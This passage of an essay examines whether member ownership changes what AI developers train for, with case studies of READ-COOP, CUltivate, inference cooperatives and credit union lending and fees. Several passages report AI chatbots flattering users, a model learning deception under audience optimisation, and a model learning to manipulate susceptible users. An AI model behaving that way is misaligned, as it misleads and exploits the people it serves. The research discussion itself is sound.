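A developer might be able to avoid the problem by asking people what they want instead of watching what they do. The best evidence for this comes from social media. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied about 800 Twitter users in early 2023. They showed each user posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had picked for that user and the latest posts from accounts the user followed, then asked about each post.

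Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the latest political posts. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political choices, which they said made them feel worse about the other side. When the researchers re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but there were signs that people would then see more posts they already agreed with.

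So asking people helped with angry posts, but it doesn't help much with flattery, which participants in Cheng's experiments rated highly. This is probably because angry posts are unpleasant enough that people can tell at once they would rather not see them, while bad advice that takes their side is pleasant to read. A member-owned developer that surveyed its members would probably handle angry content better than one that counted clicks, but it would do no better on flattery unless it waited to ask until members knew how the advice had turned out.

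### Owners, revenue and ratings

A developer might train for engagement because investors own it, because of how it earns money, or because it relies on quick reactions from users. These causes are easy to confuse, but the cases differ enough to partly separate the causes.

| Case | Source of revenue | Signals used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI characters | Mostly advertising, for the company as a whole | Rankings by engagement; usage tests | People used the characters more |
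| OpenAI, April 2025 | Subscriptions and business customers | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings; live tests | Flattery, then withdrawal |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | The same, plus about 4 to 6% from advertising | Weights undisclosed; OpenAI has said it watches return visits | No public measure |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Mostly business customers | For relationship advice, grading against a written constitution; others undisclosed | Sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations, then about half that |
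| El and Zou's experiment | None | Choices by a simulated audience | More deception |

Investors supplied the capital in the first four cases, yet the signals differ a great deal, so investor ownership doesn't commit a developer to training for engagement. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual structures that limit what ordinary shareholders can do. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation.

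Meta, the company with the largest advertising business, openly trains for engagement, as we would expect if revenue influenced what developers train for. But this is one company, and the product is a set of characters that people talk to largely for entertainment. Someone who chats with one for an hour may be getting what they wanted. Training for engagement would be more worrying in a product that people used for medical questions.

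Quick ratings are the best-supported cause of flattery, since flattery appears with advertising, without it, and in an experiment with no revenue. Ownership may still matter indirectly. Investors who expect fast growth give managers a reason to favour signals that respond quickly, and owners decide whether to accept advertising. A cooperative could refuse it, but would then need another way to pay for its free users. OpenAI says it sells advertisements because serving these users is expensive.

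An investor-owned company could probably fix much of the flattery by changing the ratings it trains on, without changing its owners. Anthropic seems to have done some of this when it trained Claude on relationship questions.

### Customers who pay for results

Defenders of investor-owned developers can reply that these companies earn most of their money from people who want work done. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business clients, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) counts 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000. Buyers of this size can check whether the code runs and compare suppliers, so a developer couldn't keep them for long by flattering their programmers.

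That article also bears on the worry about metered use. Anthropic reports that its newer model cut customers' cost per task by 40% from the previous model's. A developer trying to increase metered use would have raised that cost. Competition presumably explains much of the cut, since customers who pay too much per task can go elsewhere.

A poor reception also seems to affect developers quickly. OpenAI started to withdraw the GPT-4o update three days after finishing its release. GPT-6.2's poor reception among early testers in 2026 was at least partly to blame for the company's flat revenue, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini cites. One tester said he did not recommend the model over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding.

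This is a good reply where buyers can judge what they get, as programmers can. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was heavy enough for ordinary users to notice too. A chatbot that took people's side slightly too often would be much harder to catch, and the experiments suggest that many users would like it better. The people who ask about family quarrels also aren't the ones signing large contracts. MediaPost quotes a forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026 and only 5.4% would use Claude, so Anthropic, the company that depends most on businesses, reaches relatively few consumers.

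Business customers pay for results, but those results may include engagement. For example, a firm that builds a companion app on another company's model could want lonely people to keep talking. A member-owned developer may find little to correct in how models are trained for coding and office work. It has more room to differ in free chatbots that people use for personal advice, where users can't easily tell good advice from bad.

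### Rewards that outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside these companies can say with confidence how much engagement counts in their training. OpenAI says it considers several things when choosing rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. It says the relative weights of these affect how the model behaves, but it doesn't publish them. The public list would be the same whether user approval made up 5% of the reward or 30%.

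A promise not to optimise for time spent is similarly hard to check. It could mean that time spent is never part of the reward, that it also plays no part in release decisions, or only that nobody has set it as a target. A team could keep time spent out of the reward and still release whichever version brought more people back. We know about Meta's signals because its researchers published them, so other developers' silence doesn't show that they use no such signals.

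Outsiders can test how ChatGPT behaves, however. They could ask it the same questions through free accounts with advertising and paid accounts without it, and compare how often the replies recommend products or end with an invitation to continue. Both accounts would need to use the same model, since companies often give paying users a better one. If the two sets of replies matched, that would support OpenAI's claim that advertisements don't influence individual answers. Advertising could still have changed the model for everyone. To test that, researchers would need answers saved from before February 2026 and a way to account for OpenAI's other changes since then.

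## Do member-owned AI developers exist, and what do they train for?

At least one member-owned AI developer exists. READ-COOP, a cooperative in Innsbruck, Austria, trains models that turn photographs of old documents into text and sells access to them through an online service called Transkribus. An archive can upload a thousand pages of eighteenth-century court records and get back text that historians can search. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a year-long search found no other cooperative that openly develops and hosts its own AI for other people to use. *The Other AI* (Andi, 2026) reports that Melissa Terras, one of READ-COOP's founders, still knew of none in late 2025.

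The 2025 study had nine authors, seven of whom sat on READ-COOP's board, and only one of its two referees approved it. Its membership and financial figures are probably sound, but board members are likely to be generous about what cooperative ownership has achieved.

### A cooperative that began with grants

The European Commission paid for most of the early development of Transkribus. It gave €2.4 million to a research project from 2013 to 2015 and €8.2 million to a second from 2016 to 2019. By the end of the second project, Transkribus had more than 20,000 registered users, who paid little or nothing, and it could read handwriting with fewer than 5% of characters wrong. The team estimated that recreating its training data alone would cost €2–3 million.

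Twelve people and organisations founded READ-COOP on 1 July 2019 to keep the service going. The project had already won contracts with large archives, including the national archives of Finland and the Netherlands, and the new cooperative relied on university offices and computers for its first few months. It therefore never had to raise money for an untested model. Terras and colleagues think the cost of starting up is a major reason AI cooperatives are so rare, and they call READ-COOP an outlier.

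A share in the cooperative costs €250. An individual gets one vote, however many shares they buy, and also pays €62.50 a year. An institution gets one vote for every four shares, up to a maximum of five votes, which takes €5,000 in shares, and also pays €250 a year. In October 2024 the cooperative had 227 members in 30 countries.

| Type of member | Share of members | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|
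| Private individuals | 45% | 10% |
| Universities | 17% | 19% |
| Libraries | 10% | 21% |
| Archives | 10% | 16% |
| Companies | 6% | 10% |
| Others, such as museums and academies | 12% | 24% |

The individuals would have 45% of the votes if every institution held the minimum number of shares, and about 14% if every institution held enough for five votes. So READ-COOP doesn't follow one member, one vote, although its cap keeps any single institution from dominating. Most Transkribus users have no vote. The platform had 235,000 registered accounts in the same month, about a thousand per member.

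Users pay with credits based on how many pages they process. The general models were free until October 2020. Since January 2024, everyone has received 100 free credits a month. Members get a discount, and the most advanced models require a subscription. READ-COOP puts its surplus back into the service, so members receive their share of the earnings as better software and lower prices. It still has to cover its costs, and in early 2024 it cut its staff slightly to bring personnel costs down from 85% of turnover to 70%.

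Critics object that the core software is closed. Users can take their images and transcripts elsewhere, but the roughly 230 models the community shares on Transkribus work only there, and READ-COOP doesn't publish their weights or code. Terras and colleagues reply that a large AI company could absorb anything the cooperative published and sell a similar service. They also acknowledge that closed models and free credits help keep users from leaving.

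An investor-owned company would close its models for the same reasons. But a library that has spent years building its workflow around Transkribus can't easily switch, and a profit-seeking owner could charge it more. As a member, the library can vote against a price increase, much as the banks that bought Visa protected themselves from Bank of America. This is a good reason to want a cooperative, but it concerns the price of the models rather than what READ-COOP trains them to do.

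### What the models are for

READ-COOP released its newest general model, Text Titan II, in June 2026. Models of this kind learn from images of pages paired with correct transcripts, and many of those transcripts come from users who have corrected an earlier model's mistakes. READ-COOP judges its models mainly by their character error rate:

character error rate = (wrong + missing + extra characters) / (characters in the correct transcript)

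If a trader wrote "Mooss" and the model reads "Moose", it gets one of the five characters wrong. The word error rate, a stricter measure, counts the whole word as a mistake.

Being pleasant or bringing people back does not improve a model's score on this measure. Users' corrections provide feedback, as hearts and thumbs-up ratings do for a chatbot, but corrections can be checked against the original page, and someone transcribing a court record has no reason to prefer a pleasing transcript to an accurate one.

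The measure treats all characters alike. Reading 1765 as 1766 counts no more against a model than dropping a comma, although a family historian would care much more about the year. If the members had designed the objective, they might have given names and dates extra weight. *Introducing Text Titan II* (Prokop, 2026) mentions no such weighting.

According to Prokop, READ-COOP tested the model on 2,016 pages. It sampled the pages to represent the material people process on Transkribus, then checked them by hand. Handwriting made up 81% of the pages. German accounted for 34%, English for 13%, Dutch for 12% and French for 10%. The model's character error rate was on average about 47% lower than the first Text Titan's.

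Prokop attributes this approach to ownership. She writes that READ-COOP improves its models for the archives, libraries, researchers and family historians who are also its members, not for an impressive figure in a quarterly announcement. The test pages resemble the membership in one respect, since about a third are in German and about a third of members are in Germany or Austria.

But a specialist vendor with ordinary shareholders would probably have chosen similar pages. The sample is weighted by the number of pages processed, and customers pay by volume, so the documents that bring in the most money get the most weight. Suppose one archive processes 100,000 pages a year and 100 family historians process 100 pages each. A sample weighted by volume would contain ten of the archive's pages for every page from the historians. If the archive had five votes and each historian had one, a sample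 weighted by votes would contain twenty of the historians' pages for every one of the archive's. Because READ-COOP tests its models as a good business would, it is hard to tell from the result whether member ownership made a difference.

Transkribus's models kept the same aim when the cooperative took over from the university project in 2019. The university project was already using the character error rate, and had cut it from 12% to 6% for handwriting by 2018. The main change was that users had to pay, because the grants had ended. The university project had no investors either, so we can't tell from this what investors would have done.

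A better comparison for READ-COOP might be tranSkriptorium, a competitor started by some partners in the grant-funded research. If tranSkriptorium has ordinary shareholders, researchers could compare how the two choose their test pages and which scripts they improve first. Their technology and customers would be fairly similar, and a closer match is unlikely in such a small industry.

READ-COOP is also a poor place to look for the conflict between engagement and user benefit. Its users pay for the service and can check a transcript against the page, and the theory predicts that member-owned and investor-owned developers will behave alike under those conditions. It also carries no advertising. Terras and colleagues say advertising and the sale of data were unsuitable for the product and its users.

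Ownership may have helped READ-COOP get data. Its newer models depended on members sharing their existing transcripts. The Amsterdam city archive and the Dutch national archive were among the members who supplied 18 million words for a specialised Dutch model, which gets about 4.9% of characters wrong. Public archives may well be more willing to give their work to an organisation they partly own. One member said in a survey that worries about ethical AI made their organisation more comfortable supporting a cooperative. But archives already shared material with Transkribus when it was a university project, so a trusted public body might have done as well.

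Of the 34 members who answered that survey, only three mentioned influencing the service's direction as a reason for joining, while seven mentioned saving money and seven mentioned supporting its development. The respondents were unusually committed members of a cooperative where 29% of members attended the 2025 annual meeting. One of them asked whether READ-COOP gave priority to large institutions such as national archives or to smaller groups and private users. If a committed member can't tell whose needs come first, staff are probably not getting very detailed instructions from members' votes.

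### How well the models read

Members also need the models to be good. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, can now read old handwriting too, and historians can use them without joining a cooperative.

READ-COOP ran its own test of an earlier model, Text Titan I ter, against general models. Transkribus' *The new Text Titan I ter and how it compares to ChatGPT* reports results on 2,000 pages in 13 languages, drawn from the service's collection of 7 million pages and kept out of the model's training data. Text Titan I ter got 10.8% of handwritten characters wrong, compared with 35.0% for the best general model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On print, the error rates were 3.9% for Text Titan and 10.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral did worse than the best Gemini models.

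These figures depend partly on how READ-COOP scored refusals. If a general model declined to transcribe a page, it received an error rate of 100% for that page. Suppose a model reads four pages in five with 10% of characters wrong and refuses the fifth. Its average error rate is then

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%.

This is fair from a customer's point of view, since an empty transcript is useless, but it is a poor measure of how well the model reads the pages it does transcribe. Transkribus reports that refusals were frequent but doesn't give the number. The test pages also came from the same collection as Text Titan's training data, so Text Titan had probably been trained on other pages from some of the same archives, perhaps written by the same clerks.

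The historian Mark Humphries got a very different result with a newer model. In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* (2025), he describes testing Gemini 3 Pro with Lianne Leddy on 50 English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The documents, about 10,000 words, included letters, minutes, legal papers and journals from Britain and North America. The model got 1.67% of characters wrong, or 0.69% excluding discrepancies such as capitalization and punctuation. Humphries compares the 1.67% error rate to that of a professional typist early in their career.

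| Test | Documents | Model | Characters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transkribus | 2,000 pages from its own service; figures for handwriting; refusals count as 100% | Text Titan I ter | 10.8% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.0% |
| Humphries and Leddy | 50 English manuscripts; strict count | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% |
| | | OpenAI's model | 16.81% |

Text Titan's 10.8% error rate and Gemini 3's 1.67% can't be compared directly, because they were measured on very different pages. Humphries says that Gemini 3 made about 65% fewer errors than the previous winter's Gemini model, so the older model's error rate on his documents would have been around 5%. On READ-COOP's English pages, the best Gemini model had an error rate of 22.5%. READ-COOP's pages must have been much harder to read, or the refusals made a large difference, or both.

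Humphries also reports that Transkribus gets about 8% of characters wrong on English documents, or around 3% if users first train it on dozens of sample pages. He doesn't say whether these figures come from his own 50 documents, so they are only a rough guide.

Text Titan II should have narrowed the gap. Transkribus reports that Text Titan I ter made about 30% fewer errors than the first Text Titan, and Prokop puts the reduction for Text Titan II at about 47%. If the two sets of test pages are equally hard, Text Titan II would get about 8% of handwritten characters wrong, compared with 10.8% for Text Titan I ter. Neither comparison with the frontier models includes Text Titan II. It would now be useful to test it and the latest Gemini on the same pages, with separate results for German court hands and English letters.

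For now, a historian with a box of legible English letters would probably do better with Gemini 3, which costs about one US cent a page by Humphries's estimate. Someone with seventeenth-century German records has more reason to prefer Transkribus. Google isn't answerable to historians, but it may still serve some of them better than the cooperative they own. A developer can train for exactly what its users want and still be overtaken by a company with different priorities and a much stronger model.

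Relying on Google has a drawback that error rates don't measure. One reader of Humphries's 2026 follow-up, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, commented that Google had already shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro that Humphries had tested. Another worried that Google might stop caring whether its models could read old manuscripts. Members of READ-COOP could at least object if the cooperative proposed something similar, but it also retires models. It withdrew HTR+, an older recognition engine, in 2022.

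The follow-up also describes a way for historians to depend less on any one developer. Humphries compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and had a person check the words where the transcripts differed, about 4% of the text. The checks caught 106 of the 139 remaining errors, not counting errors in capitalization and punctuation. He has built the method into a research tool that charges users only what it costs to run. The tool gives historians some control over the quality of their transcripts, although they don't own any of the three models or have a say in their training.

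### Did CUltivate train a model?

Several newer ventures also describe themselves as cooperative or member-owned, but most of them control something other than training.

| Venture | Owners or members | What it controls | Who trained the underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUltivate | Credit unions and allied organisations | Reference material and software | Probably other companies, for the most part |
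| Public AI Inference Utility | Consumers | Access to models | Swiss public institutions |
| co/core | People who run AI jobs for each other | Members' computers | Other developers |
| Inference Cooperative | At least 50 members | Choice of models and suppliers | Other developers, including Chinese ones |

CUltivate is the only one of the four that says it has its own model. It launched in the United States in February 2026 to serve credit unions, which are financial institutions owned by their customers. Its founders were the Filene Research Institute, which studies credit unions; Vizo Financial, which has a network of nearly 1,000 credit unions; and the software company Vertice AI. In its launch release, CUltivate said that credit unions and the wider credit union movement would own a majority of it, but it was still looking for investors among them. It didn't say in the release whether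 investors' votes would be proportional to their investments. If they were, CUltivate would be closer to a company whose shareholders are its customers than to a one-member, one-vote cooperative.

The same release described the product as a "foundational AI model" trained on material from the industry. A reader could take this to mean that CUltivate had pretrained a model from scratch. A company can get good answers about credit union rules more cheaply by post-training an existing model on the relevant documents, or by leaving the model unchanged and using retrieval, in which software looks up the right documents before each answer.

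AI for FIs (2026), an industry newsletter, noted at the launch that CUltivate had named no base model and published no test results. It said post-training was more likely than pretraining, partly because CUltivate's website mentioned using existing AI models. A July interview with Philip Autry, CUltivate's chief operating officer, suggests that the platform uses retrieval. According to the summary in *Why Credit Unions Don't Trust AI* (Shoukat, 2026), the platform adds regulators' guidance, Filene's research and credit unions' financial reports to general AI models, and cites its sources. Shoukat writes for a software company that works with CUltivate and has no obvious reason to play down its technology.

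Other descriptions of CUltivate AI's platform are harder to reconcile. Vizo's product page, *Foundational, Secure AI for Credit Unions*, says the platform relies first on its own language model for credit unions and also uses others. FinovateFall's *CUltivate AI*, a profile for a September 2026 conference, calls it a "knowledge platform" with curated libraries. CUltivate probably mainly retrieves information for other companies' models to use, and it may have post-trained one of those models. Nothing it has published suggests that it pretrained a model.

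Its owners still have some influence. According to Vizo's page, a council of credit union delegates decides which material is acceptable for the system. If a loan officer asks about overdraft rules, the council's choices affect which documents the answer draws on, but not how readily the underlying model agrees with her when she is wrong, unless CUltivate has post-trained it to behave differently.

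CUltivate's users are credit union employees, not the members who ultimately own the credit unions. Its chief executive, Anthony Volpe, says in The Credit Union Connection's *Inside Cultivate* (2026) that he doesn't expect to offer a version for members for some time. He is aiming first at small and mid-sized institutions, which can't afford to build such a system alone. Economic theory favours this sort of cooperative, whose members are businesses. The credit unions want reliable compliance answers and protection for customers' data, and one of the first things CUltivate built was a filter that stops staff from sending Social Security numbers to the system. A commercial supplier would have good reason to build one too, since its customers face the same privacy rules.

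CUltivate may also face the problem that READ-COOP has with Gemini. The newsletter AI for FIs compares CUltivate with BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg trained on its own archive in 2023. BloombergGPT beat GPT-3.5 on financial tests, but GPT-4 had caught up by 2024. The newsletter concludes that the data and software around a specialised model tend to outlast the model. If so, CUltivate may have been sensible not to train much.

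### Cooperatives that run other developers' models

The remaining three ventures focus on inference, or running a trained model to answer requests. Nathan Schneider, who founded the Inference Cooperative, explains in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (2026) that inference suits a cooperative because its cost rises with use, so members can pay as they go without raising a large sum at the start.

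Schneider also advised the founders of the Public AI Inference Utility, a consumer cooperative that offers access to Switzerland's publicly developed models, such as Apertus. Members can use these models, but membership doesn't make them owners of the developer.

co/core lets people use their own computers to run AI jobs for one another and keeps a public record of completed work. Doug Belshaw and Tom Watson planned to try it with a group in 2026, but switched to SwarmLLM, which splits one model across all the computers in a room. They wanted something that a group could try together in an hour (*FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, Belshaw and Watson, 2026). With either tool, participants control the machines, but the model still behaves as its original developer trained it to.

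The Inference Cooperative has the clearest published rules. Schneider registered its web address in late September 2026 and had a basic chatbot running within a day or two. Legally, it operates under Metagov, a nonprofit research network he helps lead. The first charter gave Schneider all the power but required a change once the cooperative had 50 members, which took about a month. Under the new charter, members can adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager.

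The Inference Cooperative says its dues start at $5 a month and many members pay $15. Every member receives $15 of credit each month, whatever they pay. If half the members paid $5 and half paid $15, dues would average $10 and would cover the cooperative's inference bill only if members used no more than two-thirds of their credit. The cooperative says prices will have to change as use grows, and that members will decide how.

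Under this arrangement, the cooperative has no reason to prolong conversations unless members are buying extra credit. Any flat subscription has the same effect, whoever owns the company.

The cooperative's members can choose models that run in encrypted form for privacy, models that run on renewable power, or models that public institutions developed. The cooperative uses open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and hasn't said that it post-trains any of them. Choosing models is partly like a developer's decision about what to release, because a model that the members reject never reaches them. So far the options concern where a model came from and how it runs, not how it treats the person using it. A model that flatters people elsewhere will do the same to the cooperative's members.

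Members could change that without training a model. They could describe the missed birthday dinner to each candidate model twice, once from each sister's side, and vote to drop any model that told both sisters they were right.

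## Do credit unions treat their members better than banks treat customers?

Credit unions offer far better evidence about member ownership than the few AI cooperatives do, because they are numerous and sell nearly the same products as banks, often in the same towns. UW–Madison's *Structure Matters* (2026) counts about 4,300 credit unions in the United States, with 145 million members.

Unlike a bank, an American credit union gives each member one vote in board elections, whether they keep $50 there or $50,000. The directors are members too, and nearly all serve without pay. A credit union can't sell shares to investors as a bank can, so it builds capital slowly by retaining part of its earnings. It returns the rest to members through better interest rates or services. It also pays no corporate income tax, so taxpayers may be partly funding a member's cheaper loan.

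### Mortgages and car loans

Shahidinejad (2024), in *Consumer Finance Outcomes of Banking with Credit Unions*, linked a 10% sample of American credit reports to federal mortgage records, which gave him about 2.3 million bank and credit union mortgages from 2004 to 2017. Credit reports don't list interest rates, so he calculated them from how quickly each loan's balance fell. He mainly compared credit unions with small banks of roughly the same size.

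Credit unions charged 0.189 percentage points less than banks on average. Some of that gap could reflect differences between their borrowers. Incomes and credit scores were similar, but people who seek out a credit union may be more careful with money in ways that don't show up on a credit report. After Shahidinejad adjusted for differences in borrowers, loans, lenders and neighbourhoods, the gap fell to 0.107 percentage points.

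To deal with what the records miss, he used the location of branches. People tend to borrow from lenders near their home, but they seldom choose a home because of the lenders near it. For each house he calculated

credit union density = (sum of 1/distance for credit union branches) / (sum of 1/distance for all branches)

counting branches within 10 kilometres. A house with a credit union 2 km away and three banks 1, 1 and 2 km away scores 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17, which is fairly typical.

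The method in effect compares places instead of individual borrowers. Suppose 20% of borrowers use a credit union where density is low and 27% where it is high, which is about the spread in the data. Suppose average mortgage rates are 2 basis points lower in the high-density places. If the extra credit union borrowers are the only cause, each must be saving about 2 / 0.07 = 29 basis points. Shahidinejad's actual estimate, which adjusts for other differences between borrowers and places, was 29.5.

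| Comparison | Credit unions' rates below small banks' | Below large banks' |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 18.9 basis points | 15.2 |
| Adjusted for recorded differences | 10.7 | 4.6 |
| Based on nearby branches | 29.5 | 43.4 |

The bottom row applies only to people whose choice of lender depends on which branches are nearby, roughly a tenth of borrowers in the comparison with small banks. Shahidinejad suggests that they find it harder to shop around, and so gain more when a cheap lender is close. On a $200,000 mortgage, 10.7 basis points is worth about $214 in the first year, and 29.5 about $590. None of the gaps with large banks is statistically distinguishable from zero.

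The branch method also magnifies small errors. In the example above, the estimate would be 14 points too high if rates in the high-density places were 1 basis point lower for some other reason, such as banks cutting their own rates when a credit union is close by. Even without such problems, the margin of error for the 29.5 figure runs from about 12 to 47.

The gap has also shrunk. Measured the same way, it was 97 basis points in 2004–2008, 41 in 2009–2011 and 18.5 in 2012–2017. Before the financial crisis, banks charged high rates on as many as one loan in four, and credit unions mostly didn't do the same. This fits the theory that ownership matters most when a seller can profit from customers' poor judgment. Stricter mortgage rules after the crisis may have given bank customers some of the protection that credit union members already had.

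Shahidinejad also applied the branch method to 7.8 million car loans and found that credit unions charged 46 basis points less than banks. UW–Madison reports a separate estimate by the economist Jordan van Rijn, who compared credit union members with bank customers of similar income and credit history. Members saved an average of $84 a year on new-car loans and $118 on used-car loans.

Comparisons like van Rijn's may be too favourable to credit unions. His later paper with Shahidinejad and Stillerman, *Non-Profits, Competition, and Risk Segmentation in Consumer Lending Markets* (2025), found that people with credit union car loans default less often than bank borrowers with the same credit score, so any lender could afford to charge them less.

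They also studied what happened after large banks merged. In the areas where mergers reduced competition most, banks raised their car loan rates by about 8 basis points relative to other areas, while credit unions cut theirs by 16. Defaults also rose at the banks and fell at the credit unions. The three economists conclude that safer borrowers had moved to the credit unions, which could then charge lower rates. A member-owned firm may therefore seem to treat people better partly because it attracts customers who cost less to serve.

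### When borrowers fall behind

In Shahidinejad's study, 0.7% of credit union borrowers were at least 90 days late with a payment three years after taking out a mortgage, compared with 1.4% at small banks and 1.6% at large ones. Credit union borrowers' credit scores were already improving faster before they took out the loan, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the lender. The branch method generally supported the difference with small banks, though less precisely, and gave mixed results for large banks.

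Leniency is one possible explanation. When a mortgage was at least 90 days late, credit unions granted relief, such as a pause in payments, in 4.1% of cases, and small banks did so in 3.4%. These loans ended in foreclosure, repossession, a write-off or debt collection in 28% of cases at credit unions and 32% at small banks. The differences are modest, and the figures are simple averages. Most of the difference between the lenders is in how many borrowers got into serious trouble at all.

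Credit unions charged less than small banks at every credit score, and the discount was largest for the 30 to 40% of borrowers with the lowest scores, who were most likely to struggle with a higher payment. The lower prices may have helped keep them out of financial trouble. Credit unions also charged about the same for refinancing as for a home purchase loan, whereas banks priced the two differently. Shahidinejad sees this more uniform pricing as a sign that credit unions try less hard to maximise profit, although his data are too limited to settle the details.

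Credit unions also keep more of their loans, reselling 30% of their mortgages within the calendar year, compared with 60% at small banks and 68% at large ones. A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower stops paying, so it has reason to check that the borrower can afford the loan and to step in early if the borrower has trouble paying. Late mortgage payments were less common at lenders that resold fewer mortgages. But a bank owned by investors could keep its loans too, so this part of credit unions' record may not depend on member ownership.

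*Credit Unions and Low-Income Areas* (Wilkinson, 2025) offers another explanation, which is that credit unions may know their borrowers better. Wilkinson compared people in poorer areas who opened a credit card or took out a small loan at a credit union with similar people who went elsewhere. Among established borrowers with low credit scores, the late payment rate was 4.2 percentage points lower for the credit union group, from a baseline of 9.8%. She shows that better knowledge of borrowers, for example from conversations that never reach a credit report, would be enough to produce results like these. This sort of data therefore makes it hard to distinguish a lender that knows its members well from one that cares about them. Her results are also sensitive to her decision to leave out the first 21 months of each credit card, when banks often charge no interest.

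### Managers' pay and forgone profit

Credit union executives have less to gain from profit than bank executives do. *Do credit unions have distinct objectives?* (van Rijn, Zeng and Hueth, 2023) compared the pay of credit union chief executives with that of their counterparts at similarly sized community banks. The bank executives earned 15 to 20% more in total, and a far larger share of their pay was based on performance. This is partly because a credit union has no shares to give its executives. But its board can still pay cash bonuses for growth or earnings. CU Management, a trade magazine, reports that boards that hire outside pay advisers tend to move closer to market practice, which often includes such incentives.

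In *Banking on the Firm Objective*, Cororaton (2019) tested whether credit unions give up profit when it conflicts with serving members. She looked at standard mortgages, which lenders usually sell to government-sponsored agencies. During the financial crisis the agencies raised their fees, which made these loans less profitable for both banks and credit unions. An institution that sought only profit should have made fewer of them.

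A study of more than 130 million loan applications compared banks and credit unions lending in the same neighbourhood in the same year. Their lending grew in parallel until 2008. After that, credit unions lent 10 to 20 percentage points more than banks, at lower profit margins. The pattern held after controlling for size, debt, exposure to the financial crisis and the taxes banks paid.

This is some of the best evidence that credit unions pursue a different objective, because a shock changed what was profitable while ownership stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that members were better off. Cororaton notes that her analysis doesn't address whether encouraging households to borrow is good for them. A credit union could produce the same result by trying to lend as much as possible without considering how the loans affected people, much as a chatbot developer could try to maximize usage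 without considering its effect on users.

### Fees for lapses of attention

A bank or credit union charges an overdraft fee when it covers a payment that exceeds the account balance, and a non-sufficient funds fee when it refuses the payment. Firms can profit from people's lapses of attention through these fees, as they can through chatbot engagement. Someone who checked their balance could often avoid the fee, just as someone who noticed the time might close the chatbot and go to bed. If member ownership stops firms from profiting from such lapses, credit unions should depend less on these fees than banks do.

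The evidence suggests that credit unions don't treat their members better. The Financial Health Network, an American research organisation, had estimated that credit unions collected 18% of all overdraft and non-sufficient funds fees in 2023. Large credit unions didn't have to report this revenue separately until 2024. Once they did, Gdalman, Falgout and Silberman (2025), in *Overdraft, NSF Fees Bigger Burden Than Previously Estimated*, raised the organisation's estimate to 45%, or $5.4 billion of the $12.1 billion collected in 2024. That is about $37 per credit union member.

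Credit unions hold only about 8% of the banking industry's assets. That figure understates their role in household banking, because banks also do a great deal of business with large companies. But large credit unions have been slower than large banks to drop non-sufficient funds fees. Almost two-thirds of banks with more than $10 billion in assets had stopped charging these fees by the third quarter of 2023, while only 4 of the 20 credit unions of that size stopped between 2021 and that quarter.

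Members don't seem to get overdraft fees back through cheaper loans. In January 2025, economists at the National Credit Union Administration, which regulates American credit unions, published a comparison of 444 large ones. Those that collected more in overdraft fees per member also tended to charge slightly more for other services, and their mortgage rates were no lower. Among federally chartered credit unions, those with the highest fees also had a wider margin between what they earned on loans and investments and what they paid savers, at 3.31% compared with 2.59% for those with the lowest.

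These are simple correlations, and credit unions with high fees may serve riskier borrowers, which would explain the wider margins. The economists also compared credit unions with one another, not with banks, so a credit union with high fees might still be cheaper than a nearby bank. The fees were a small part of revenue at most of the credit unions, with a median of 3.5%, although one got 18.2% from them. But Todd Harper, the regulator's chairman at the time, said in the announcement from NCUA (2025) that people who could least afford the fees often paid an outsized share of them.

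Members' votes may not solve this, because the fees fall unevenly. Suppose a credit union has 100 members, and ten of them pay $370 a year each in overdraft fees while the rest pay nothing. If it abolished the fees and recovered the money equally from everyone, the ten would each save $333 and the other 90 would each pay $37 more, so the 90 would outvote the ten to keep the fees. A member-owned chatbot would have the same problem if a few lonely or compulsive users brought in much of its revenue. Most members might never notice, since Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that a model can learn to manipulate susceptible users and not others.

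Members also need information about these fees. Banks with more than $1 billion in assets have had to report the fees since 2015, which may be one reason those banks changed sooner. The credit union regulator published figures for individual institutions for only one year, so members have lost the easiest way to compare their credit union with others.

### How much is the tax exemption worth?

Credit unions could treat members better than banks do simply because they don't pay tax. DeYoung, Goddard and colleagues tried to measure this in *Who Consumes the Credit Union Subsidies?* (2019). They used data on 2,580 small banks from 2005 to 2017 to model how profit-seeking lenders behave. They then worked out how much potential profit each credit union gave up, and compared it with a nearby bank of similar size.

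The average credit union earned less than its matched bank by 75 basis points of assets a year, or about $750,000 for an institution with $100 million in assets. DeYoung and colleagues attribute slightly more than half of the difference to the tax exemption and the rest to the absence of shareholders who expect a return. Over 90% of the difference went to members, almost all of it as higher interest on savings. Very little went to overstaffing or other waste, even though few members attend meetings and nobody can profit by taking over a badly run credit union. This is some evidence against the worry that the managers of a cooperative will spend its surplus on themselves.

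On these figures, a little under half of the advantage would remain if credit unions paid tax as banks do. Even then, today's members would get better rates partly because earlier members couldn't take a share of the accumulated capital with them when they closed their accounts.

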